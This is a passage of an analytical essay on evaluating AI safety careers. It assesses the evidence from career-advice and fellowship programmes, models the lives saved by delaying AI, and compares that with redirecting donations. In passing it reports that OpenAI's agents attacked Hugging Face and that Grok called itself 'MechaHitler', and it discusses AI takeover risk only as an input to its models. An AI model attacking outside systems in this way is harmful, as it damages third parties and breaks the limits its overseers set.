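80,000 Hours shifted its active effort in early 2025 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Its recent figures are therefore more relevant to existential risk, although it still lists jobs in other causes. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports these results for its three services that work with individual job-seekers or employers.

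| Service | Activity in 2024 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Career advice calls | 9,444 applications, 1,317 calls | Average usefulness rating of 6.03 out of 7 |
| Job board | 961,519 clicks on vacancies | 142 people known to have found an opportunity |
| Searches for employers | 129 searches, 3,960 names sent | 24 placements from 491 searches since 2023 |

80,000 Hours gave about one call for every seven applications, so its advisers mostly talk to people who sought advice and were then selected. Those people rate the calls as useful, but the ratings don't measure whether anyone changed jobs. Advisers have also started approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. Those calls might reach more outsiders, and 80,000 Hours could learn a lot by reporting their results separately.

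People who browse a job board for high-impact work have usually accepted the case for doing it, but the board may still have told them about a job they would have missed. 80,000 Hours thinks the true number of placements could be up to three times the number it knows about. Its count includes volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. According to its *Half-year update* (2026), it later surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 more placements. Among the 45 employers with usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates had come from the board.

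The organisation spent $10.38 million in 2024, or about $73,000 for each of the 142 known placements. If the true number of placements was three times as high, the figure falls to about $24,000. Neither figure is the cost of a changed career, because the budget also paid for articles, podcasts and advice, and because some of the 142 people would have found similar work without the board.

The searches provide better evidence that 80,000 Hours makes a difference to employers. In the first half of 2025, it counted 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone who was not already being considered and had not applied by another route. But employers often find people without this help. In an August 2026 advertisement for a job on the search team, 80,000 Hours said that roughly half the people eventually hired for the roles it worked on had never been in its database.

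80,000 Hours' advertising comes closer to testing the argument on outsiders. Over two and a half years, the organisation spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, and gained many newsletter subscribers. An internal analysis in 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. Staff had already noticed in 2023 that people who arrived through marketing seemed less inclined to use its advice. Some of them may just have needed longer, since people take about two years on average to make an important career change after first hearing of 80,000 Hours. Still, the organisation reported that strangers responded less well than people who found the site themselves, although it had every reason to hope otherwise.

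### Courses for newcomers and fellowships for researchers

BlueDot Impact runs online courses on AI safety that take 25 to 40 hours, in one intensive week or part-time over several. Most students begin with a course on where AI is heading and what people could do about it. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes this course as suitable for experts who want to redirect their skills, people heading for AI safety jobs, and newcomers. Recent classes have included teachers and lawyers, so some students may well be outsiders. But the course is meant for newcomers who are already "serious about making big moves", and a teacher who spends 25 hours studying AI risk probably thinks the concern has some merit.

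BlueDot Impact says that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, and that it has more than 10,000 alumni. If that rate applied to all of them, at least 2,500 would have found such roles, over twice the 1,100 or so full-time workers in the 2025 count of the AI safety field. The rate may apply only to recent classes. If not, many of the roles must be ones that the count leaves out, such as general policy posts in government. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a definition of an impactful role.

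MATS, one of the largest research fellowships, pairs about 120 fellows at a time with about 100 established researchers, who choose whom to work with. In 2024 it surveyed participants in its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people (46 per cent) replied, and 78 per cent of them were working on AI alignment or control. This included 49 per cent who had jobs or internships and 29 per cent who were doing independent research and may not have been paid.

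The low response rate makes a large difference to the estimate. The 72 people who replied were 46 per cent of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni in all. About 56 of the 72, or 78 per cent, were doing this research. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing it, the true share was 36 per cent. The answer is probably between 36 and 78 per cent, because people with good news are more likely to reply but plenty of successful researchers ignore surveys.

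Other training programmes choose people who have already taken a step towards the field. ML4Good, which runs short residential courses for about 20 people, asks for applicants who are motivated to work on AI safety and have, for example, taken a BlueDot course or attended a university group's events. The same person could therefore appear in the results of a student group, a course and a fellowship. Each may have helped, but adding their totals would count one career change three times.

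TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* reports a more modest kind of success. TARA is a part-time course that takes people through a standard set of technical exercises. Nineteen participants estimated, on average, a 41.8 per cent chance that they would have finished the exercises alone. If they were right, the course more than doubled the chance of completion for those who finished. It taught skills to people who wanted them, which is valuable even if it changed nobody's opinion of AI.

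### From 450 applications to one extra career

The 2022 edition of the alignment course that BlueDot later ran shows how quickly the count can shrink from applicants to people who change careers because of a course. The organisers received 450 applications, offered 342 places and put the cost at £440 per student, or about £150,000 if everyone accepted. They did not measure career changes as BlueDot now does, so the calculation below uses BlueDot's current figure of 25 per cent and assumes that everyone finished. The later rows are guesses about what would have happened without the course.

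| Stage | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 450 | £334 |
| Received a place | 342 | £440 |
| Found an impactful role (25%) | 86 | £1,760 |
| Extra recruits, if half would have moved anyway | 43 | £3,520 |
| Extra recruits, if four-fifths would have moved anyway | 17 | £8,800 |

Even the 17 extra recruits may have added less than 17 careers' worth of work. If the runner-up for each job would have done it 90 per cent as well, the field gained the equivalent of 1.7 careers, at a cost of £88,000 each, which is 50 times the figure in the third row.

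The course might still be good value. Paying an AI researcher for a 30-year career cost $6 million in the earlier calculation, so even £88,000 for recruitment adds little. The cost of the course matters much less than whether the recruit does something that nobody else would have done. For a funder, it also matters whether there is money to employ the recruit.

The discount is a guess because nobody has measured it for this course. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the course at BlueDot, wrote in 2024 that people take such a course because the topic already interests them, so the organisers will never know which of the participants' later steps the course caused.

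### The applicants who just missed

A good comparison group would greatly reduce the need to guess. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) looked for one in the published results of 17 programmes, including MATS and BlueDot. Donors have put at least $70 million into programmes like these. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programmes. She found that none had published a comparison group of any kind, including a follow-up of rejected applicants, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

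Some of the highest percentages were the hardest to check, because the programmes reporting them had not published impact reports. LASR Labs, which trains AI safety researchers, told potential applicants that 90 per cent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship said in a donation appeal that 70 per cent of its alumni (58 out of 83) had similar outcomes. AI Safety Camp, one of the less well-funded programmes, was the only one that had paid for an outside assessment and published all of it. The assessor warned that the camp's researchers were already interested in the field and might have entered it without the camp.

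Thomas-Walters proposed comparing people who only just got into a programme with people who only just missed. Suppose a fellowship accepts applicants who score at least 80. Those who scored 80 are probably not much better than those who scored 79, so if the accepted group is far more likely to be working in AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship probably made the difference. Researchers could look up most of the jobs on public profiles, though they would need a lawful basis for using the old application scores.

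The method suits this field because selectors' judgements are noisy. One senior researcher went back over his early ratings of 60 junior researchers. The average rating had barely changed, but individual ratings had typically shifted by more than a point out of ten. He had originally considered one of the two who did best somewhat above average and the other below average.

Small classes are the main difficulty. If half of the applicants just above the admission cutoff and 30 per cent of those just below it ended up in the field, a study would need roughly 90 people on each side to have a good chance of distinguishing that gap from luck. But LASR Labs takes only 12 to 16 people at a time. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling several programmes, which would show whether they work as a group but not which works best.

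Someone who narrowly misses MATS may join a similar fellowship the next month. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would then measure the advantage of MATS over similar fellowships. That is useful for choosing between fellowships, but it could hide a large effect of having fellowships at all.

Several readers also objected that a few exceptional people may produce most of a programme's benefit. An organiser from ML4Good said that its courses are mostly for the best three participants, whose later work may outweigh that of the other 12 combined. A study of people near the cut-off would miss them, and an average would not show how much they contributed. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. That may be true, but a programme can also affect what they do once they enter. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, says that Apollo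 Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, would not exist without MATS.

### What MATS says it is for

Ryan Kidd of MATS answered that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to ensure that each of them owes the job to MATS. The programme deliberately picks the strongest applicants. In its survey, 78 per cent of respondents said that a publication of theirs possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, 14 per cent said the programme had brought one forward by one to six months, and 10 per cent said by more than six months. The first figure is hard to use because it combines "probably" with "possibly", which can cover a wide range of likelihoods.

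Thirty per cent of alumni also said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen would often have found another way into the work, so at least some of the programme's success comes from selecting them. Without the programme, though, many of them could have started later or less well prepared.

How much an earlier start is worth depends on AI timelines. Six months is a sixtieth of a 30-year career, but a tenth of the time left if very advanced AI arrives in five years. Kidd uses short timelines to argue against a randomised trial. He fears that a lottery among applicants would waste the time of top mentors, who volunteer and insist on choosing their own fellows, and that results would take 6 to 18 months. That worry is reasonable for a lottery, but it doesn't apply to a comparison of past applicants, which wouldn't change how mentors choose future fellows.

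Kidd also pointed out that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has investigated MATS in detail but hasn't published the results. It may have better evidence than outsiders do, but other donors and applicants deciding whether to leave a job can't use it.

The criticism prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment reports the response rate and the full cost per outcome. It had no comparison group, but ML4Good promised to try to include one for its next class.

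### How long do they stay?

The MATS survey offers some evidence on retention, because respondents had finished the programme between several months and about two years earlier. Only one of the 72 was working on making AI more capable. But a survey at a single date can't distinguish people who worked on alignment throughout from people who left and came back. People who had left the field also had less reason to answer.

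A newer survey, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, doesn't settle the question either. It analyses answers from 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025. The most respondents came from recent classes, and many of them had not had time to leave. The survey report also warns that respondents lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and that their views of what MATS did for them are subjective.

Some announced career moves never happen. HIP, which helps professionals move into high-impact work, removed a small number of transitions from its totals for this reason. Few organisations have an incentive to make such corrections, and those that count intentions, as 80,000 Hours did with its early plan changes, would never need to. A programme could check the same public profiles after one, three and five years and report on everyone who took part, including those it could not find. MATS's first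 class began in the winter of 2021–22, so it could already do the three-year check but not yet the five-year one.

### Student groups and calls with researchers

University groups reach people before they start their careers. A quarter of respondents to Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey named such a group among their main influences, but the survey could not include students who came to two meetings and never returned. Better figures from the groups themselves would help, but Thomas-Walters reports that Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, has just raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

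Groups also persuade people in ways that a web page cannot. Adam, whose career story appears in the last section, made most of his close friends in an AI safety reading group. Friends can make a risky career change bearable, but they can also make it harder to point out a flaw in the argument. Dave Banerjee, who resigned as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group in 2023, criticised poor standards of reasoning in student groups, argued that their retreats could be manipulative, and thought that paying student organisers might do harm. He wrote with some anger and drew mostly on his experience of one group.

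Organisers could fairly reply that rowing clubs and chapel choirs also help their members become friends and hope they will stay. High drop-out isn't necessarily a bad sign either, because a student who leaves after three weeks may have found the argument unconvincing and felt free to go, as people should in a group without social pressure.

Members who agreed mainly to belong should drift away from the group's views once they graduate and move to another city, while those who found the argument convincing should change less. To distinguish social pressure from persuasion, someone with no connection to the group would have to survey everyone who attended a first meeting, including those who left early, and survey them again a couple of years after graduation.

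Calls with working researchers avoid much of the social pressure and reach people who could contribute sooner. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in 2022 and later founded Arkose, which offers such calls. The follow-up to those interviews had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how much an hour's conversation achieves. A service with more requests than it can meet could offer half of the people a call now and the other half a call in a year, then compare the two groups' work just before the second group's calls. Both groups would be equally interested, though more interested than most researchers, since they had asked for a call.

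### Books, videos and protests

Mass campaigns reach far more outsiders than any course does. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, became a *New York Times* bestseller. It argues for stopping the development of superintelligence, and a reader who agreed could act on that by writing to a politician, without changing careers. The only before-and-after figures so far come from the Harvard audience that heard Soares speak, and they cover beliefs, not career changes.

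80,000 Hours has made a video about the book. Its two earlier videos did much better than it had expected. The first told the story of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops very quickly, and the second covered the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) gives the reach and cost of those two videos. The table also includes figures for paid videos, taken from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

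| Campaign | Views | Cost, including staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027* video | 8.9 million | about $160,000 |
| 80,000 Hours' "MechaHitler" video | 2.7 million | about $174,000 |
| Episode of the science channel SciShow, sponsored by ControlAI | 1.8 million | not given |
| Another paid collaboration by ControlAI | 1.6 million | not given |
| All videos on ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and 2026 | just over 8,000 | not given |

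ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, evidently reached many more people by paying for access to someone else's audience. But a view means little by itself. On average, people watched 29 per cent of the *AI 2027* video, or about ten minutes. Messinger, who runs the video team, writes that the team has no good data on who is watching or whether the videos change what they do. The team wants viewers to act on what they learn but was not yet sure what to ask them to do.

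She suggests that an hour of watching may be worth anywhere from a third to a 300th of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. The *AI 2027* video cost 11 cents per hour watched, so the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. One reader of 80,000 Hours' review divided the organisation's whole 2024 budget by its hours of engagement and got $18 per hour. The video could therefore be one of the most cost-effective things 80,000 Hours has done, or slightly less cost-effective than its work as a whole.

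A campaign could matter even if it led very few people to change careers. If one view in a million led somebody to change careers, the *AI 2027* video would have caused nine changes, at a cost of about $18,000 each. An ordinary survey of viewers would almost certainly miss those nine people. Asking every applicant to a course or fellowship what first interested them in AI risk would be more likely to find them, though an applicant who remembers the video may have been worried about AI before watching it.

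People can also spread a message without being convinced by it. Hank Green, a popular science presenter who worked with ControlAI on the SciShow episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes the various views of AI seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He still gave the warning the very large audience that ControlAI needed.

Other groups are training more presenters. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced video-makers for eight weeks, on condition that 60 per cent of what they made in that time concerned AI's effects on society. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. Their work changed for a while, which makes them an unusual case of outsiders taking up the subject, but they also received support for doing so. The topics they cover a year after the fellowship would be a better test of whether they were convinced. The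 Future of Life Institute, another campaigning non-profit, has funded 30 projects to make videos and similar material, and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, held its largest protest so far in London in February 2026, and around 300 people came. Their attendance is a stronger sign of commitment than several thousand people watching a video, because protesting takes more effort. Some may spend years as unpaid organisers, which a count of career changes would miss. Others will already have been working on AI safety. Listing everyone's jobs at the time of the protest and a year later would distinguish new recruits from people who already worked in the field.

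Campaigns can succeed in ways that recruitment figures don't measure. A small team at ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures, which may matter more than a few extra researchers. But frightened audiences can also act harmfully. After somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, industry figures blamed the rhetoric of people who warn of extinction, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an account in the name of the alleged attacker had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. This doesn't show that the book caused the attack, just as views of a video don't show that it caused anyone to change careers.

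## How much could one career do by influencing AI timelines?

PauseAI and ControlAI want to delay the most dangerous kinds of AI, and someone they persuade could spend a career on the same aim, for example by campaigning for a moratorium. Other people plan their careers around AI timelines without trying to change them. A student who expects very capable AI by 2028 may skip a doctorate because she would finish it too late.

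### Planning around the date

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question whether short timelines favour dropping everything else to work on AI now. Forethought, which published the note, is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. MacAskill and Taylor consider three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development by itself: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each, they ask how much good a given effort would do if that date were correct, and call this its leverage. They leave aside how likely each date is.

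Their main example is work to stop AI systems from seizing control. Its value is the reduction in the chance of a takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without one. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator then uses AI to rule forever. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities: that no tiny group gains control of nearly everything, that no other catastrophe strikes, that enough people with good values hold power, and that society doesn't later go wrong in working out what to value. They multiplied the four to get a score, where 1 would mean that a near-best future was certain.

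| Score if no AI takeover occurs | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's four estimates for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which doesn't change the order. Both put 2035 first. An arrival in 2027 scores lower mainly because sudden progress could let a few people seize power, and one in 2045 scores lower mainly because China would be more likely to lead.

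If a researcher could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrived in 2035, she would therefore have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI arrived in 2027 for the earlier date to offer more leverage. If she thought AI was twice as likely to arrive in 2035 as in 2027, she would need to cut it by roughly 2.6 to 3.1 points.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet the first condition, because skilled people would be scarcer than money if time were short. It advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, since money and staff need time to grow. Effective altruism has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by two to six. Work on other problems, such as preventing coups that use AI, probably has the most leverage if AI takes ten years or more.

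Few outsiders have relevant experience, so most of them could contribute more if AI arrives later. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that people already at AI companies or in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines and school pupils on longer ones, even if they all agree about the forecast. There is still some reason for outsiders to favour work aimed at short timelines. A commenter on the forum post *Broad timelines* expects such work to stay useful if AI arrives late, and thinks work aimed at long timelines would be less useful if AI arrives early.

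These scores are weak evidence about any particular career. Taylor and MacAskill describe several of their inputs as "illegible guesses" and say that on a different day they could easily have ranked 2027 first.

### Moving the date

People can try to delay AI in several ways. A civil servant can draft licensing rules, a campaigner can build support for a treaty, an employee of an AI company can press for longer safety checks, and an engineer can turn down a job that would speed AI up. A simple model can value all of these:

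V = p × D × (r × N − b)

V is the expected number of lives saved, and p is how much the person raises the chance that the delay happens. D is the length of the delay in years, r is the fall in the risk of catastrophe for each year of delay, and N is the population. Finally, b is the number of deaths per year that earlier AI would have prevented. The model resembles the earlier cost-per-life calculation, with time in place of money.

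If delaying AI by a year reduces the risk that it kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points (r), the delay saves 8 million of the world's 8 billion people in expectation. But about 60 million people die each year, and AI might prevent some of those deaths through better medicine. If it would prevent 10 per cent of them, the delay leads to 6 million deaths, and the net gain is 2 million lives. Above about 13 per cent, the delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

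| Fall in risk per year of delay | AI would prevent 5% of deaths | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | −2.2 million | −5.2 million | −29.2 million |
| 0.1 points | +5 million | +2 million | −22 million |
| 1 point | +77 million | +74 million | +50 million |

If a one-year delay to AI saves a net 2 million lives, someone with a 1-in-10,000 chance of securing it saves 200 lives in expectation. A career that delays AI by an expected 35 minutes would match the 133 lives saved by the donor who gives $20,000 a year. But if AI would prevent 20 per cent of deaths, the same delay would cause a net loss of about 270 lives.

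Delaying AI by a year pushes back every stage of developing and spreading new treatments by a year, so the total number of extra deaths equals the number AI would prevent in a year once the treatments had spread. The time treatments take to reach patients is therefore not a reason to set b low. But AI can only prevent those deaths if it doesn't cause a catastrophe first, so anyone who puts that risk at 10 per cent should reduce b by a tenth.

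Counting future generations makes delay look much better. Suppose another 25 billion people will be born, the middle of Thorstad's low range. A year's delay then saves 33 million lives, and it is worthwhile unless AI would prevent more than 55 per cent of deaths. With the 10^16 future lives that Bostrom once imagined, a year's delay saves 10 trillion, which is more than AI could save even by ending all death. Counting future generations adds little to the harm from delay, because someone born in 2100 loses nothing if a cure for cancer arrives in 2041 instead of 2040.

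Delay leaves future generations exposed to other dangers for longer. Ord's estimate of 3 per cent a century for engineered pandemics is about 0.03 percentage points a year. If safe AI would remove that danger, r falls from 0.1 to 0.07. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these two kinds of risk against each other. In such a model, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year removes more risk from AI than it adds from everything else. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. He also worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more.

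### Would people alive today want to wait?

Bostrom has now examined the question with future generations left out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise prove fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that with superintelligence everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when:

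(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Those limits apply to a choice between building it now and never building it. Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under his basic formula is about nine years from a starting risk of 50 per cent, eight months from 20 per cent, and zero from 10 per cent. Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace, because very fast progress soon finishes the work and waiting achieves too little when progress is very slow. The best waits are somewhat longer if people discount distant years or dislike gambling with their lives.

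The basic formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because it assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. That would be 200 million deaths among 8 billion people, more than three times the real number, since much of the world's population is young. At a 10 per cent risk, a year's delay is worthwhile under the formula only if it removes about 2.2 points of risk. With the actual death rate, the threshold is about 0.6 points. That is still six times the 0.1 points in the example above, so someone who accepts Bostrom's medical hopes, counts only living people and expects safety to progress that slowly has no reason to spend a career delaying AI, and might even choose to speed it up.

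The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this reasoning alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that many living people care about future generations, and that hardly anyone would accept a serious chance of being killed in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

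Bostrom concedes some of this. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he replied that he would not endorse this stance all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view. In the paper's preface, he explains that he had planned a second analysis of how to minimise existential risk, but left it out because of length and may never write it. Most longtermists would need that second analysis before choosing a career.

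### Does delay make AI safer?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 came too early, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous models by studying the weaker ones that existed then. If the risk is 10 per cent and two years would halve it, r is 2.5 points a year, and delay is worthwhile even if AI would end all deaths. But the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project put the total risk at 0.12 per cent, so by their estimate any delay could remove at most 0.12 points.

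Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks a year or two would be far too little. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. Bostrom would wait to pause until a system capable of superintelligence is ready, because researchers could then test the system itself. He expects very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, then fairly rapid progress for about a year, then diminishing returns. On his view, a campaigner who wins a year's pause now may have won it too early.

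The main argument against delay is that it helps less careful rivals. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that waits longer than its lead loses first place to a competitor, and if that competitor is less careful, the delay could increase the risk. Amodei therefore attaches conditions to slowing down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft.

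The danger of delaying AI depends on who does it. Bostrom thinks it relatively attractive for a company to use up its lead on extra precautions, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also drive the work abroad or into the armed forces. A worldwide ban would need strict enforcement, which could become oppressive, and the ban might become permanent. If enforcement were loose, countries that cheated or refused to join would carry on alone.

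A failed campaign can do harm. If advocates demand a pause that never happens and no disaster follows, people may ignore the next warning. The model assumes that failure does no harm, but someone with a 1 per cent chance of success should subtract from her expected impact any harm she might do in the other 99 per cent of cases.

Forethought's scores apply to worlds in which AI arrives later for any reason, so they don't show that delaying AI from 2027 to 2035 would improve the future. If AI arrives late because it is hard to build, progress will probably stay slow once it arrives. But if governments hold it back, chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime, and abilities could jump when the restrictions end.

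### How much delay did 2026 bring?

There was little evidence about whether anyone could slow AI down until 2026, when several companies did so voluntarily. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, and put its largest planned training run on hold. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Amodei's essay of 12 September linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the essay, and OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for independent evaluators.

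Governments did not agree to a slowdown. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The White House later supported independent evaluators in a voluntary accord and set up a hotline with China for AI incidents. Both measures could make a future slowdown easier to arrange, but neither delays AI development by itself.

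At the end of November Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its latest model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors, and Anthropic agreed to try 14 days. Lifland has modelled how these measures would affect when AI fully automates AI research and when it can do nearly all white-collar work.

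| Waiting period, applied throughout | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay does much less. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues while the training run waits, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The announced length of a pause is therefore a poor guide to D. At a net gain of 2 million lives a year, two or three days are worth about 11,000 to 16,000 lives, which is a lot for one decision but far less than a year's delay would be worth. Meanwhile, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

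These events suggest that a delay of days or weeks is achievable, at least after a frightening incident and when the companies choose it themselves. They are much weaker evidence for spending a career seeking a delay of a year or more. A delay that long would use up most or all of the American lead, so it probably needs an agreement between two governments that both reacted badly to the idea.

### What did any one person cause?

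Amodei said he called for a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build better AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He did not credit the employees' letter or Coxon's resignation, though they may have influenced him anyway or made other people more receptive. Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation brought safety concerns into the mainstream. But Coxon resigned about two months after the attack, when an insider's warning was bound to get more attention than usual. He might have changed little in a quieter year.

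Suppose the field's roughly 1,100 workers together raised the chance of a one-year delay by 10 percentage points. If the credit is divided equally, each worker raised that chance by about 1 in 11,000, which amounts to about 180 expected lives if a year's delay saves a net 2 million. This is only a rough guide, because a few people probably account for most of any effect, and one more recruit may add much less than the average.

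Amodei has far more influence than most, since he could announce Anthropic's delay himself. But he admits that a company at the front of the field accelerates it. If Anthropic's existence has brought dangerous AI forward by even a week, a delay of two or three days does not make up for it. He argues in the company's defence that it makes the whole industry safer, which in the model would lower the risk directly instead of buying time. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says the rivals then take more interest in it. If so, even a junior employee's choice of employer can have some effect. Amodei obviously stands to gain if people believe this account, and Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day he announced the delay.

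A person can refuse to work on more capable AI without a campaign, but refusing usually achieves less than it seems to. Suppose 5,000 engineers together bring advanced AI forward by two years, or three and a half hours each. If one of them refuses the job and the runner-up speeds up AI by 90 per cent as much, the refusal delays AI by about 21 minutes. That delay saves 80 lives if AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, but leads to more deaths if AI would prevent a fifth.

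A nurse or teacher would not have worked on building AI anyway, so they can't slow its development by refusing such a job. Most outsiders could influence timelines only through policy and advocacy, where one person's effect is hardest to estimate.

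## Is redirecting large sums of money worth more than influencing AI timelines?

Some outsiders with no technical training control a good deal of money. They run family foundations, draft aid budgets or choose investments for pension funds. One of them could keep her job and send the money somewhere better. The expected number of lives she saves is:

V = c × M × (e1 − e0)

The number of lives a person saves by redirecting money depends on how much she moves, what share of it would not have moved without her, and how many more lives each dollar saves in its new use than in its old one. Suppose she moves $1 million from programmes that save a life for every $50,000 to programmes that save one for every $5,000. The money then saves 180 more lives than it would have before. If half of it would have moved anyway, she saves 90 people.

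Suppose a career spent delaying AI saves 500 lives in expectation. If a year's delay saves a net 2 million lives, that career needs a 1-in-4,000 chance of securing the year. The 500 figure is generous, since the earlier example credited the average worker in the field with about 180 lives. The table shows how much money someone would have to redirect to save 500 people instead. This comparison uses illustrative inputs and is not a finding about real careers.

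| Cost per life in the new use | Old use saves nobody, and none would have moved anyway | Half would have moved anyway | Half would have moved anyway, and the old use is half as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| $375 | $190,000 | $375,000 | $750,000 |
| $5,000 | $2.5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| $37,500 | $19 million | $37.5 million | $75 million |

The top and bottom rows use the optimistic and pessimistic guesses about AI safety work, and the middle row uses roughly what it costs to save a life through a good health charity. Someone free to support any cause would not knowingly pay $37,500 to save a life when malaria nets can do it for far less, so the bottom row matters only for money that has to go to AI safety. In the middle row, she needs to redirect at most $10 million, or about $333,000 a year for 30 years. Many people control budgets of that size at work, though few earn that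 much.

The estimate of 500 lives is also less certain than the malaria figure, because delaying AI could cause more deaths than it prevents. Money for malaria nets might achieve less than the donor hoped, but it is unlikely to cause deaths.

Counting future generations strengthens the case for delaying AI. If another 25 billion people are still to be born, the career is worth about 6,750 lives, and matching it through health charities takes $34 million instead of $2.5 million. But counting them also raises the value of donations to AI safety. The cost per life saved that way falls from $375 to about $91, so about $600,000 would match the career. A longtermist therefore has a strong reason to prefer the delay to malaria nets, but a much weaker one to prefer it to funding other work on AI.

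### Donations

Grantmakers can move the largest sums per person. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main funders of AI safety, with estimates that are often best guesses from public information. Dividing each funder's expected 2026 giving by its number of full-time staff in this area gives a rough idea of how much money each person handles.

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Money per staff member |
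|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 8 | $12.5 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $30 million | 8 | $3.8 million |

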